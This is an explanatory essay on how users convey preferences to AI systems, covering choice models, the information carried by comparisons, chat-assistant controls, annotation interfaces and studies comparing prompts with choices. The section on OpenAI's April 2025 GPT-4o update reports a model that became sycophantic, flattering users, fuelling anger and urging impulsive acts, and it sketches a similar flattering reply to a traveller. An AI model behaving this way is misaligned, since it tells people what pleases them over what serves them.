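# Expressing preferences to AI systems: what prompts, comparisons, critiques, constraints and examples convey and lose

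## What does a system need to know about a user's preferences?

Someone who wants a text, a program or a travel plan from an AI system can describe the result, choose between several results, score or criticise them, set conditions, supply examples or edit the output by hand. Preference learning, a branch of machine learning, turns such signals into an estimate of what the person wants. Its mathematics predates chatbots. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces it to models of how people distinguish perceptual stimuli and how they choose between means of urban transport. *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) claims that current generative AI offers "limited support for versatile human preference expression". Judging that claim requires knowing what kinds of preference people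 might want to express.

### The parts of a wish

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a trip to a city where she has an evening appointment. She cares about price and travel time, and she must arrive by 18:00. The assistant finds five candidates, which are possible answers that the user may judge.

| Trip | Price | Travel time | Arrival | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €400 | 14 h | 16:00 | −22 |
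| B | €600 | 9 h | 17:00 | −21 |
| C | €300 | 22 h | 15:00 | −28 |
| D | €350 | 8 h | 21:00 | −15, but too late |
| E | €700 | 9 h | 16:30 | −23 |

The last column is calculated as utility = −2 × price in hundreds of euros − hours of travel. Both terms are negative because she prefers to spend less money and less time. The 2 means that she would accept two more hours of travel to save €100. D scores much higher than B but arrives three hours late, so B is the best trip she can take.

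To choose B from her request, the assistant has to know which qualities matter. Price and hours do, but the airline and the number of stops don't. It also has to know how price and hours trade off. Let r be the weight of €100 relative to one hour. Its true value is 2, but the assistant doesn't know that. If r were above 2.5, A would be better than B, and if it were above 8, the 22-hour trip C would be best. E is never the best choice, because B takes just as long and costs less. The assistant also has to know about the 18:00 limit, which it can't infer from r. Finally, it has to know the circumstances in which these preferences hold. If her employer pays, r drops. If someone cancels the appointment, D becomes the best trip on the list.

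A real assistant has no utility column. Latent utility is an assumed numerical measure of how good each candidate is for the user. Dutta and colleagues call it latent because it underlies the user's judgments, but neither the system nor the user can access it directly. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) also assumes that people compare options using true utilities that they could not write down if asked. In Dutta and colleagues' version, the utility has several dimensions, here price and time, which some rule combines into one number. It can also change over time, because users revise their goals as they work. The traveller's fixed formula therefore makes the assistant's task easier than it would be in practice.

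A hard constraint is a condition that a candidate must meet to be acceptable, such as arrival by 18:00. A soft preference is a quality the user wants more of but would trade against others, such as a low price. Hard constraints rarely leave only one candidate. Four of the five trips arrive in time, and many different programs can compile and do the same job, so the system needs soft preferences to choose among them.

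The line between the two kinds is less firm than the definitions suggest. Dutta and colleagues point out that a program that does not run may still be worth something if the expert can easily repair it. Similarly, D may be worth choosing if the traveller can move her appointment. D is 6 units better than B, which at r = 2 is worth €300 or six hours of travel, so she should move the appointment if doing so is less trouble than that. An assistant that deletes D without telling her gives her no chance to consider this.

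The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the assistant treats the 18:00 constraint as a mild preference, or doesn't know about it, and sees her choose B over D. Since D is cheaper and faster, only negative weights can explain her choice, which would mean she enjoys spending money. The assistant recorded her choice correctly but reached an absurd conclusion because it treated a constraint as a trade-off.

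### The forms of expression

A *prompt* describes the wanted result in words. A *pairwise comparison* is a judgment that one of two candidates is better, and a *ranking* puts several candidates in order. A *rating* gives one candidate a score. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10. A *critique* is a written statement of what is wrong or right with a candidate, and sometimes why ("too long, I'd arrive exhausted"). A *stated constraint* is a condition that every acceptable candidate must meet. A *rubric* is a list of separately checkable criteria, often weighted, for scoring a candidate. An *example*, which roboticists call a demonstration, is a result the user already considers good, such as last year's booking. An *edit* is a change the user makes to the candidate itself.

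Metz and colleagues add a form that people often use in conversation, a judgment about features rather than a particular candidate, as in "overnight buses are awful". They don't claim that their list of six types is complete.

### Feedback as a choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a paper about robots, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe many of these forms in the same terms, so that they can be compared despite looking so different. They propose that every act of feedback is a choice from a set of options, and that people tend to choose options with high utility (which they call reward).

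A system needs to know which options the user was choosing between. A pairwise comparison shows both options on the screen, but in most other feedback the options are implicit. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person who switches a robot off. She could have left it running, and the robot should learn from the fact that she did not.

Utility belongs to behaviours, which here are trips, and not to sentences or presses of an off-button. The model therefore also needs a *grounding function*, which maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. Switching the robot off stands for "whatever it did so far, then nothing", and leaving it alone stands for "whatever it was about to do". The button press can then be treated as a comparison between two courses of events, which both have utilities.

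| What the traveller does | Options she chose from | What they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks B over A | A and B | The two trips |
| Writes "arrive by 18:00" | All requests she might have written | For each request, the trips that fit it |
| Shows last year's booking | Every trip she could have booked then | Those trips |
| Changes a detail of A | A as offered, A as changed | The two versions |
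| Gives A a thumbs-down | Thumbs up, thumbs down | Up: A. Down: the trip she had expected |
| Stops the assistant as it books A | Stop, let it continue | No booking, or A |

For the thumbs-down row, Jeon and colleagues rely on experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner based on how it performed relative to their expectations. Someone who hoped for a better trip can therefore give a decent one a thumbs-down.

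The rule that connects choices to utilities is

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × utility of what the choice stands for).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we compute the right-hand side for every option and divide each result by the total to get probabilities that add up to 1. If an option stands for several trips, we use their average utility. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows she makes fewer mistakes, and at infinity she always picks the best option.

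If the traveller chooses among the four trips that arrive in time, she picks each 25% of the time when β = 0. With β = 1 she takes B 66% of the time, A 24%, E 9% and C almost never. With β = 3 she takes B 95% of the time. Mistakes are common when the options are close in value and rare when one is much worse, which is roughly how people behave.

There are two standard ways to justify the exponential. Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. The formula follows from fixing how far short of the best a person falls on average and assuming nothing else about her; the larger the shortfall, the smaller β. Zeng and colleagues instead add a random disturbance to each utility at the moment of choice and assume the person takes the option with the higher total. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but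 lopsided, the result is exactly the same rule. Both derivations show what one has to believe to use the formula, but neither is evidence that people choose this way. The formula remains in use because it is convenient, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and switching off.

The assistant needs to reason in the other direction, from the choice to the utility, which it can do with Bayes' rule. Suppose it considers r = 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally likely, assumes β = 1, and sees the traveller pick B over A. A traveller would make this choice 95% of the time if r = 1, 73% if r = 2, 27% if r = 3 and 5% if r = 4. The assistant's probabilities for the four values therefore change from 25% each to 48%, 37%, 13% and 2%. It is now fairly confident that r is 2 or less, but the value it considers most likely,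 1, is wrong.

A system cannot learn everything about a user's utilities from their choices, however many it sees. Adding 100 to every utility in the first table changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on differences between utilities. Doubling every utility and halving β also leaves them unchanged. Zeng and colleagues note that, in general, no single utility function fits such data best, and that getting a unique one requires fixing the value of some reference option.

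### Where the choice model goes wrong

When the options are implicit, the system has to guess what they were. Suppose the traveller writes only "arrive by 18:00". Four trips fit this request, and they average €500 and 13.5 hours. If she had written "the fastest trip that arrives by 18:00", only B and E would fit, at an average of €650 and 9 hours. The longer request would save an average of 4.5 hours for an extra €150, which is worthwhile for anyone with r below 3. An assistant that assumes she considered both requests will take her silence about speed as a sign that her r is above 3, and will lean towards A. But perhaps she never thought of the longer request. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner misreads people's feedback when it is wrong about which options they had in mind, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists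 this among the field's problems.

The same kind of reasoning can also help a system infer preferences from a user's choice of words. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a flight-booking game similar to the trip example. One player saw a set of weights over eight flight features, hidden from the other player, and had to steer that player in ordinary English towards the best of three flights, over several rounds with new flights each time. The dataset contains 2,568 messages from 813 games. If a player asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the expensive one, her wording indicates that the airline matters to her but leaves open whether she likes expensive flights. A model that used this clue was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used the words only to identify a flight. Even players who tried to spell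 out all their preferences left the trade-offs ambiguous, although they could see their own weights on the screen, which real travellers cannot do.

A second weakness is that the formula uses β to model every departure from the best option as random noise, whereas the traveller rejects D every time and for a reason. With r = 2, β = 1 and no knowledge of the time limit, the formula gives her about a 1 in 400 chance of preferring B to D. If she repeatedly prefers B, an assistant that keeps to the formula must distort either r or β to fit her choices. Jeon and colleagues warn that adapting with a wrong model of the human can do more harm than good, and they don't expect their scheme to fit every type of feedback.

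### Where language models come in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting language models to human judgments, uses the simplest case of the choice formula on a large scale. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, developers first train the model to imitate good answers. Labellers then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their verdicts to predict a score for any answer. The two-option version of the formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the verdicts. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. All of this happens before the traveller types anything, so the scores reflect the labellers' tastes, and she has to convey her r to the system some other way.

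### How much one choice can carry

In information theory, a choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, or one bit for two options, two for four and three for eight. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained on random rewards, contains a short proof for the case of someone who picks one of N trained models. Once the list is fixed, the pick amounts to an index with N possible values, which can hold no more than log₂ N bits. The same argument applies to a traveller choosing from a list of trips.

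Real choices between two options convey less than the maximum of one bit. Identifying which of four equally likely values of r is correct takes two bits. Comparing A with B supplies 0.44 bits on average, because a traveller with β = 1 sometimes chooses the option they like less. Comparing B with E supplies only 0.07 bits, because everyone who dislikes paying prefers B, and the answer is informative only because people with different weights make mistakes at different rates. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes that learning from comparisons alone can require an enormous number of them, with later answers likely to add less than earlier ones. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly describes comparisons as easy to collect but low in information.

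Words can convey far more information. Someone who writes twenty words, choosing each from a thousand plausible ones, conveys up to about 200 bits. Much of that information reflects phrasing and politeness, and the system still has to work out which part concerns the trip. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that language conveys a great deal of information per judgment, but that capturing it in a reward model is hard.

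Bits alone are not enough to rank the forms of expression, because they measure how much uncertainty an answer removes, whatever the uncertainty was about. If the assistant asks the traveller whether she would pay €100 to save an hour and a half, a careful answer separates r = 1 from r = 2. That can provide a full bit, but the assistant books B either way. Asking whether she must arrive by 18:00 also provides at most one bit, but the answer makes the difference between booking B and missing an appointment. *Probe with Participation Trophies* includes the same caveat with its proof: a single bit can decide between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

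Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) turned this objection into a method in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. The usual method picks the question that should reveal the most about the utility function's parameters. It treats every parameter as equally important, including those that affect only a few candidates. Ellis and colleagues first decide what the learned utility is for, such as ranking candidates correctly, then pick the question whose answer should bring the utilities that remain plausible closest to agreement on that. Once those utilities all produce the same ranking, further questions are pointless, even if the parameters are still uncertain. They tested this in a synthetic environment, on a simulated assistive robot and on language data, and report gains of up to 85% over the usual method in learning utilities that carry over to new settings.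 That is their best result, and it concerns only comparisons, but the argument for the method doesn't depend on the size of the gain.

Whether a question is wasted therefore depends on what the system will do next. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a learner that maximises information about the utility itself may carefully measure how bad a situation is when it already knows to avoid it. A researcher who studies people's preferences for their own sake may want that measurement. The traveller's assistant needs to know more than tonight's booking requires, but less than the researcher. Tonight's booking is the same whether r is 1 or 2, but next month, when a faster train costs €100 more and saves an hour and a half, the traveller will want the ticket if r is 1 and not if r is 2.

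## Which forms of preference do today's interfaces accept?

How much of this the traveller can convey depends on what her assistant lets her do. Dutta and colleagues think current systems let people do too little. They give three reasons why generative AI is an unreliable partner for experts: it struggles to keep track of complex work, it offers "limited support for versatile human preference expression", and it doesn't adapt to the person's preferences as the two work together. On the second point, they later say that experts should be able to give explicit instructions, choose between two options, rank options and express preferences in other ways, but that current products "do not facilitate such multi-modal preference incorporation". Here "multi-modal" refers to several kinds of feedback, not mainly to images or sound.

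### The GPT-4 Turbo demonstration

The paper's evidence is a worked example in which an expert writes a program with GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview, November 2023). The expert asks for complete Python code that uses particular modules, but the model does not follow this instruction. It produces a complete program only after repeated prompting with fragments of code, and that program still has faults. When she asks for a change to one feature, the model also changes another and introduces an error. She then edits the code by hand, replacing hard-coded assumptions with general variables. The model processes the edited code as more text in the conversation. The system does not mark the change as hers or infer that she would probably want the same change elsewhere.

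The model ignored an instruction and broke a neighbouring feature, but these failures are poor evidence for a claim about expressing preferences. The expert said what she wanted and the system accepted her words, but the model failed to act on them. A better model could fix both problems with the same interface. The model was already a year old when Dutta and colleagues submitted the paper in December 2024, and one example doesn't show how often its successors make these mistakes.

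The hand edit is a better example. A stronger model might infer why the expert replaced those assumptions, but only if the product is designed to identify which changes were hers, and it can use that inference next week only if the product stores it. HAI-Co², the framework that Dutta and colleagues propose, includes a step that asks a language model to list the user's preferences after each response. When a user deletes the "Utilities Module" from a specification, the system records that she prefers to leave it out. Products could do this without a new kind of model. Until they do something similar, the complaint about edits still applies, even though GPT-4 Turbo is obsolete.

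### What an interface could accept

Calling support limited requires some idea of the full range of feedback people could give. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback along nine dimensions. These are applied below to two things the traveller might do.

| Dimension | Possible values | Thumbs-down on trip A | "Never put me on an overnight bus" |
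|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, none | Evaluate | Describe |
| Expression | Explicit, implicit | Explicit | Implicit |
| Engagement | Proactive, reactive | Proactive | Proactive |
| Relation to other options | Absolute, relative | Absolute | Absolute |
| Content | One instance, a feature, the context | One instance | A feature |
| Actuality | Observed, hypothetical | Observed | Hypothetical |
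| Time span | Step, segment, episode, all behaviour | Episode | All behaviour |
| Number of choices | Two, several, infinite | Two | Two (allowed or not) |
| Exclusivity | Only source, one of several | One of several | One of several |

Metz and colleagues call feedback explicit if a program can read its value directly, as with a button or a slider. They count language as implicit, even a sentence as clear as hers, because the system has to interpret it. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews 411 papers on fitting AI systems to human values, mostly published between 2019 and January 2024. It instead counts conversation as explicit feedback, along with written principles, ratings, rankings, sketches and gestures. Its examples of implicit feedback include the options that a person discards and the clues in how she writes. A claim that products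 neglect "implicit feedback" could therefore mean different things under the two definitions.

The difference in the engagement row affects which experiences get rated. If an assistant asks for a rating after every trip, the ratings cover all of them. If a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is optional, most answers get neither, and Metz and colleagues point out that the ratings people do give tend to mark very good or very bad experiences. Treating requested and volunteered ratings alike will therefore give a wrong picture of how satisfied users are. Designers also have to decide whether to count a missing rating as approval.

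Metz and colleagues note that commercial chat systems often restrict people to binary feedback, meaning a thumbs up or down or a choice between two answers. This is a fair description of the buttons, but people can also type their preferences in the text box. Shen and colleagues found that research on training models relies mainly on ratings and rankings, whereas studies of people using AI include a wider range of interactions, such as sketches and location information. Many of these are research prototypes, however, so the traveller may not find the same range in a product.

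### What users can do in a chat assistant

By late 2026 she has quite a few controls, but they affect different things. A message changes the current answer, a setting can change later answers, and some buttons mainly help the developer. The last column assumes a personal account whose owner allows training on its data.

| Control | This answer | Later answers to her | Training of later models |
|---|---|---|---|
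| Prompt or follow-up message | Yes | In the same chat, or through memory | Possible |
| Standing instructions | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Memory | Yes | Yes | Possible, through the original chats |
| Style settings | Yes | Yes | Possible where they accompany a chat |
| Thumbs up or down | Not directly | Not directly | Possible, with the whole chat |
| Choice between two answers | She picks one | Not directly | Possible; also used for testing |
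| Editing a draft, approving a plan, answering a multiple-choice question | Yes | In the same session, or through memory | Possible, with the session |

The text box accepts nearly every form of preference. A user can type "B, then A, then E, and nothing that arrives after 18:00", which contains a ranking and a hard constraint. They can also type a score, paste last year's booking or write a rubric. The claim that interfaces don't accept varied preferences is therefore false if taken literally. But Dutta and colleagues also want the system to combine these signals into a picture of what the user wants and keep that picture up to date. The model has to interpret a ranking in a chat message afresh each time, and the ranking may have no effect on the next trip.

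Standing instructions last longer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes a text field that applies to all of a user's chats, with a limit of 1,500 characters on the cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others. The traveller might write that she would rather save money than time. That's true of her holidays, but the assistant may also apply it to a trip that her employer pays for, unless she thought to include that exception. Memory saves her from writing everything down, but the assistant may still apply a remembered preference in the wrong circumstances. OpenAI's temporary chats don't create or update memories, so she can use one for a trip she doesn't want the assistant to remember.

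The style settings are much narrower and concern only tone and layout. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that OpenAI added four in December 2025, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Each can be set to more, less or default, which makes 81 combinations, or at most 6.3 bits by the calculation in the previous section. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the settings apply to the current chat and to new ones, alongside any custom instructions, memories and chosen personality. These preferences can conflict. In OpenAI's example, a saved memory that asks for serious, professional answers may override the personality the user picked, and instructions in the chat can change the style again. Users may need some trial and error to find out which preference applies.

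A thumbs-down is mainly feedback to the developer, not the assistant. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumb may send the entire conversation to training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company similarly stores a rated Claude conversation, including any custom styles, for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback and doesn't combine it with her other conversations. This protects her privacy, but ten thumbs-downs on overnight buses won't create a personal record of her dislike of them, so she has to say in the chat if she wants a different trip.

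Side-by-side choices serve the developer too. Google occasionally shows users of AI Studio, its tool for trying out models, two answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer, to learn which outputs people find helpful. OpenAI has done the same in ChatGPT. In a forum post called *Stupid Feature*, one user complains of receiving two answers that differed only in a capital letter, and at other times two wrong ones. Another user, in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, reports deleting the chat whenever the question appears. Two complaints don't establish how common these problems are, but a developer that records only the winner can't distinguish "B is excellent" from "B is slightly less bad", and it learns nothing from users who delete the chat instead of choosing.

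Some assistants, particularly those for programming, also let users edit a draft directly, approve a plan before work starts or answer multiple-choice questions. These controls are useful because users can correct the system before it spends a long time on the wrong thing. Their effect on later work is less certain. OpenAI's and Anthropic's explanations of how they use data for training discuss conversations as a whole and don't single out edits as evidence of user preferences. This is weak evidence, since privacy pages may leave out technical details, but it gives no reason to think that the complaint about edits is out of date.

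All these controls concern how the assistant should answer. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of feedback features in interfaces to language models, argues that companies should put less effort into fitting outputs to specific users' preferences and more into discussing with the public what the models are for. Users can't take part in that discussion by giving a thumbs-down.

### What annotators can do

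Annotators, who judge a model's outputs so that developers can train it, use other interfaces. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six of these interfaces, three for reinforcement learning agents and three for language models. What annotators see differs considerably across the six, but their judgments always end up as pairwise comparisons.

In three of the interfaces, annotators choose directly between two options. In the oldest, they watch two clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one, with separate keys for a tie and for "can't tell". In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic project, they choose between two answers. DxHF also shows two answers, but first breaks them down into individual claims and links the ones that correspond, so that annotators can see where the answers differ. An annotator may know exactly which claim decided her choice, but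 the feedback used for training still records only which answer was better.

The other three accept something richer and convert it:

- For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The developers turned each ranking into all its possible pairs, which makes 6 for four answers and 36 for nine.
- In Visually Cluster Ranking, annotators draw a loop around clusters of similar situations on a map and put the clusters in order. The system converts this into comparisons between pairs of situations.
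- In Interactive Groupwise Comparison, annotators compare two groups of behaviours, and the system samples pairs from the groups.

If an annotator ranks four trips B, A, E, C, converting the ranking into six pairs loses no information, because the order can be rebuilt from them. But training may treat the pairs as six independent opinions when they all come from one ranking. InstructGPT's developers addressed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which reduced overfitting. Preferences between groups are harder to convert. Someone who prefers trains to buses as a group has not said that the worst train beats the best bus, yet a sampled pair may compare those two.

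Pairs are convenient because the Bradley–Terry model takes them as input, so a developer can change the interface without changing the training method. Shi's six examples are a preliminary selection, so they can't show how common this is. But Shi argues that researchers often treat the interface as an implementation detail, and suggests that future interfaces could also collect ratings, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions. These wouldn't make much difference unless the training method used them too.

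### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used feedback from ordinary users in training an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later because of this behaviour.

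OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that the update became sycophantic through a combination of changes. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, and the weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

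This doesn't show that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said more generally that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A thumbs-up could plausibly have this effect, though. Suppose the traveller is tempted by trip D, which is cheap and fast but would make her miss the appointment, and the assistant tells her that missing it is a brave and healthy choice. She gives the answer a thumbs-up. The next day she regrets the decision, but she is unlikely to change her rating. The developer receives a positive score for the answer, with no sign that it was pleasant to read but bad for her.

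OpenAI's tests relied on similar signals. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new model, and the company looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the model. The standard evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on the launch specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users' signals were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' remark was vague, and its importance is easy to see in hindsight, but it pointed to a problem that the favourable scores did not show.

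After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that a single default couldn't capture every preference among 500 million weekly users. It promised a choice of personalities and a way to influence conversations with real-time feedback. The warmth setting added in December gives people some control over tone. Turning it down makes answers more neutral but no shorter or less complete. A traveller who wants the assistant to tell her when her plan is bad still has to ask for that in words.

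## Why do prompts leave out part of what the user wants?

The traveller can type anything into the text box and still get the wrong trip. If she asks for "the cheapest trip that arrives by six", her request is precise, but she gets C, which she would hate. It costs €300, takes 22 hours and is the worst of the four acceptable trips. If she asks for something "cheap and quick", her request is underspecified, meaning that several results would satisfy it and she wants only some of them. D fits this request best, but it arrives three hours too late.

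Prompts fail like this for three reasons. First, the user sometimes can't put a preference into words. Few people could say that they would accept two more hours of travel to save €100, even if their bookings reflect that trade-off. Second, she sometimes doesn't think to mention something she could easily say, such as an appointment. Third, the model sometimes doesn't act on what she says, as when GPT-4 Turbo ignored the expert's instructions in the example from Dutta and colleagues. A better model is the obvious remedy for the third problem, but it helps with the first two only if it can guess what the prompt leaves out.

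### Preferences that are hard to put into words

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their preferences to an AI agent better by describing them or by making choices. They open with a case much like the traveller's, in which someone asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover, but their experiment used lotteries (gambles with known prizes and probabilities).

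Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote a prompt in their own words telling an AI agent how to choose for them. While writing, they could look back at their choices and at figures such as each lottery's average payment, and they had to stay on the page for at least a minute. Later they made 13 new choices. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the participant's first 13 choices and another copy the prompt, then counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted. A cash bonus could depend on what either copy picked, so participants had a reason to write a useful prompt. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose prompts contained no information and 23 who had pasted in text, which left 267.

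| What the agent received | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The participant's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap of three percentage points between prompts and choices is statistically reliable but small, since it amounts to about 0.4 of a question out of 13. It looks larger when compared with the first row, because a prompt adds six points to what the agent could guess anyway and the choices add nine. Two choices were enough to match a prompt if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to catch inconsistent attitudes to risk. Two choices from easy questions were not enough, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

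Claude's prompts, in the fourth row, help to explain the gap. They contained only information from the choices, yet they predicted almost as well, so text can carry the information that people left out of their own prompts. Participants' prompts averaged 239 characters and Claude's 1,546. The result depends on which model writes the prompt. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better than the participants' own, although GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it read Claude's.

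Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty articulating their preferences. I would be cautious about inferring this from prompt length alone, because someone who writes only two sentences may know more about what she wants than she wrote.

The gap was also smaller among participants who were more patient and more comfortable with AI, which could reflect either skill or willingness. But lack of effort can't be the whole explanation, since even the players who tried to spell everything out in Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game failed to do so.

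People with complicated preferences provide better evidence of real difficulty. Someone may prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when both probabilities are divided by four, to 25% and 20%. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out this reversal. To describe her preferences properly, this person has to explain both how much she values money and how she feels about certainty. The first 13 questions could reveal up to four reversals of this kind. Each reversal a participant showed was associated with a drop of 4.1 points in the accuracy of prompts, but only 2.6 points in the accuracy of choices. Among people who showed none, the two methods were about equally accurate.

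Users can't easily tell which method suits them. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and prompts for 28%, with the rest tied. Ellis and Huang asked all participants whether an agent should receive their choices or their prompt. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that worked better for them, which is not significantly better than chance.

Lotteries allow a clean comparison, but they differ from most tasks people give AI systems. Each lottery is fully described by numbers, there are only two to choose from, and the participant's later choice supplies the right answer. Many of the later questions were also close variants of earlier ones, sometimes with the prizes multiplied by ten, which favours an agent that has seen the earlier answers. Someone who wants a retirement speech usually has no record of 13 choices between speeches. Even if she had one, the model couldn't learn from it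 that the retiring colleague plays golf, so her prompt has to supply facts as well as tastes. But a speech has many more qualities than a lottery, so the trade-offs among those qualities may be even harder to write down. The experiment gives good reason to think that short prompts convey trade-offs poorly, but it gives little reason to replace prompts with choices in open-ended work.

People can also be wrong about what they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to compare situations in which they might want help drafting a text. The effort of composing the text strongly predicted their choices and urgency didn't predict them at all, yet when asked directly, they ranked urgency first. A system built on their stated preferences predicted their choices 57.7% of the time, worse than naive baselines, while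 one built on their behaviour was right 61.3% of the time. The situations were imaginary, and Ellis and Huang point out that the stated preferences came from rating scales, not free text. Still, the study shows a problem that longer prompts wouldn't solve, because a user can sincerely write "help me when I'm in a hurry" and give the system a clear instruction that doesn't match her own choices.

How much harm such a prompt does depends on the model, because following a prompt more closely helps only when the prompt is right. Ellis and Huang also gave agents both the prompt and the choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time.

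### Things the user doesn't think to mention

A user with an appointment could easily add "by six" to the prompt, but it is hard to remember, before any trips appear, that arrival time will matter.

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) defines the gulf of envisioning as the distance between a person's initial idea and a prompt that anticipates what the model needs to produce a good result. In the paper's example, a user types "Write a toast for Taylor" and gets something generic. A better prompt would explain that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, and ask for a five-minute toast that includes a joke and wishes Taylor well on the golf course. To write that prompt, the user has to plan much of the toast first.

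People who do a task themselves discover many of their requirements along the way. Subramonyam and colleagues compare prompting to explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one. People leave out steps because nothing in front of them brings those steps to mind. Similarly, a traveller who reads a timetable herself sees the arrival times and remembers her appointment, but she loses that reminder if an assistant reads the timetable for her.

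Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf into three gaps:

- The *capability gap* concerns how to set up the task. Cutting two pages to one requires decisions about what to keep, and most people have never spelled out how they make them.
- The *instruction gap* concerns wording. The user may not know whether "punchy" or "heartfelt" will get the tone she wants.
- The *intentionality gap* appears when the answer arrives. A user who stated only a goal may have no picture of a good result to compare it with, so she can't easily tell whether the model could do better.

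The last gap makes trying something and then correcting it less reliable than it sounds. People tend to fixate on the first solution they see and improve it in small steps, even when a quite different one would suit them better. A traveller who sees A first may look for a cheaper version of it and never ask about trains.

The paper bases its argument on research on writing and problem solving, and doesn't measure how often prompts fail for these reasons. It also gives a good reason to write short prompts, which is that planning takes effort. When an adequate toast will do, just stating the goal may be sensible. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the gulf of envisioning a core challenge, and recommends both interfaces that help people formulate requests and models that understand people better.

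An interface could show the user how the assistant interprets her request before the work begins. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, use the term *specification alignment* for the process by which a person and an AI system agree on the desired outcome. If a user types "Write a TODO app", for instance, the assistant might reply that it will write one in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items. The user may not have thought about deadlines or reminders, but she can now see that the description lacks them. The process can also teach her what the system can do.

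This lets the user check a short description, which is easier than remembering everything in advance. It only works if the description includes the relevant point. "I'll look for a cheap, fast trip on Thursday" won't remind the traveller of her appointment, but "I'll look for a cheap, fast trip on Thursday, arriving at any time" probably will. The assistant has to know which of its assumptions are worth mentioning. It could also ask her, but some users won't have formed a preference yet.

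### Requests that arrive in pieces

Even when users state their requirements, models don't always follow them. This is now rarely a problem for a single clear instruction. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models satisfied a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but did worse with long lists. Models can also fail to follow explicit instructions that build up over a conversation. In *CAPITU* (2026), a test in Brazilian Portuguese, GPT-5 met every instruction across three turns in 90% of conversations, and GPT-5.2 did so in 73%.

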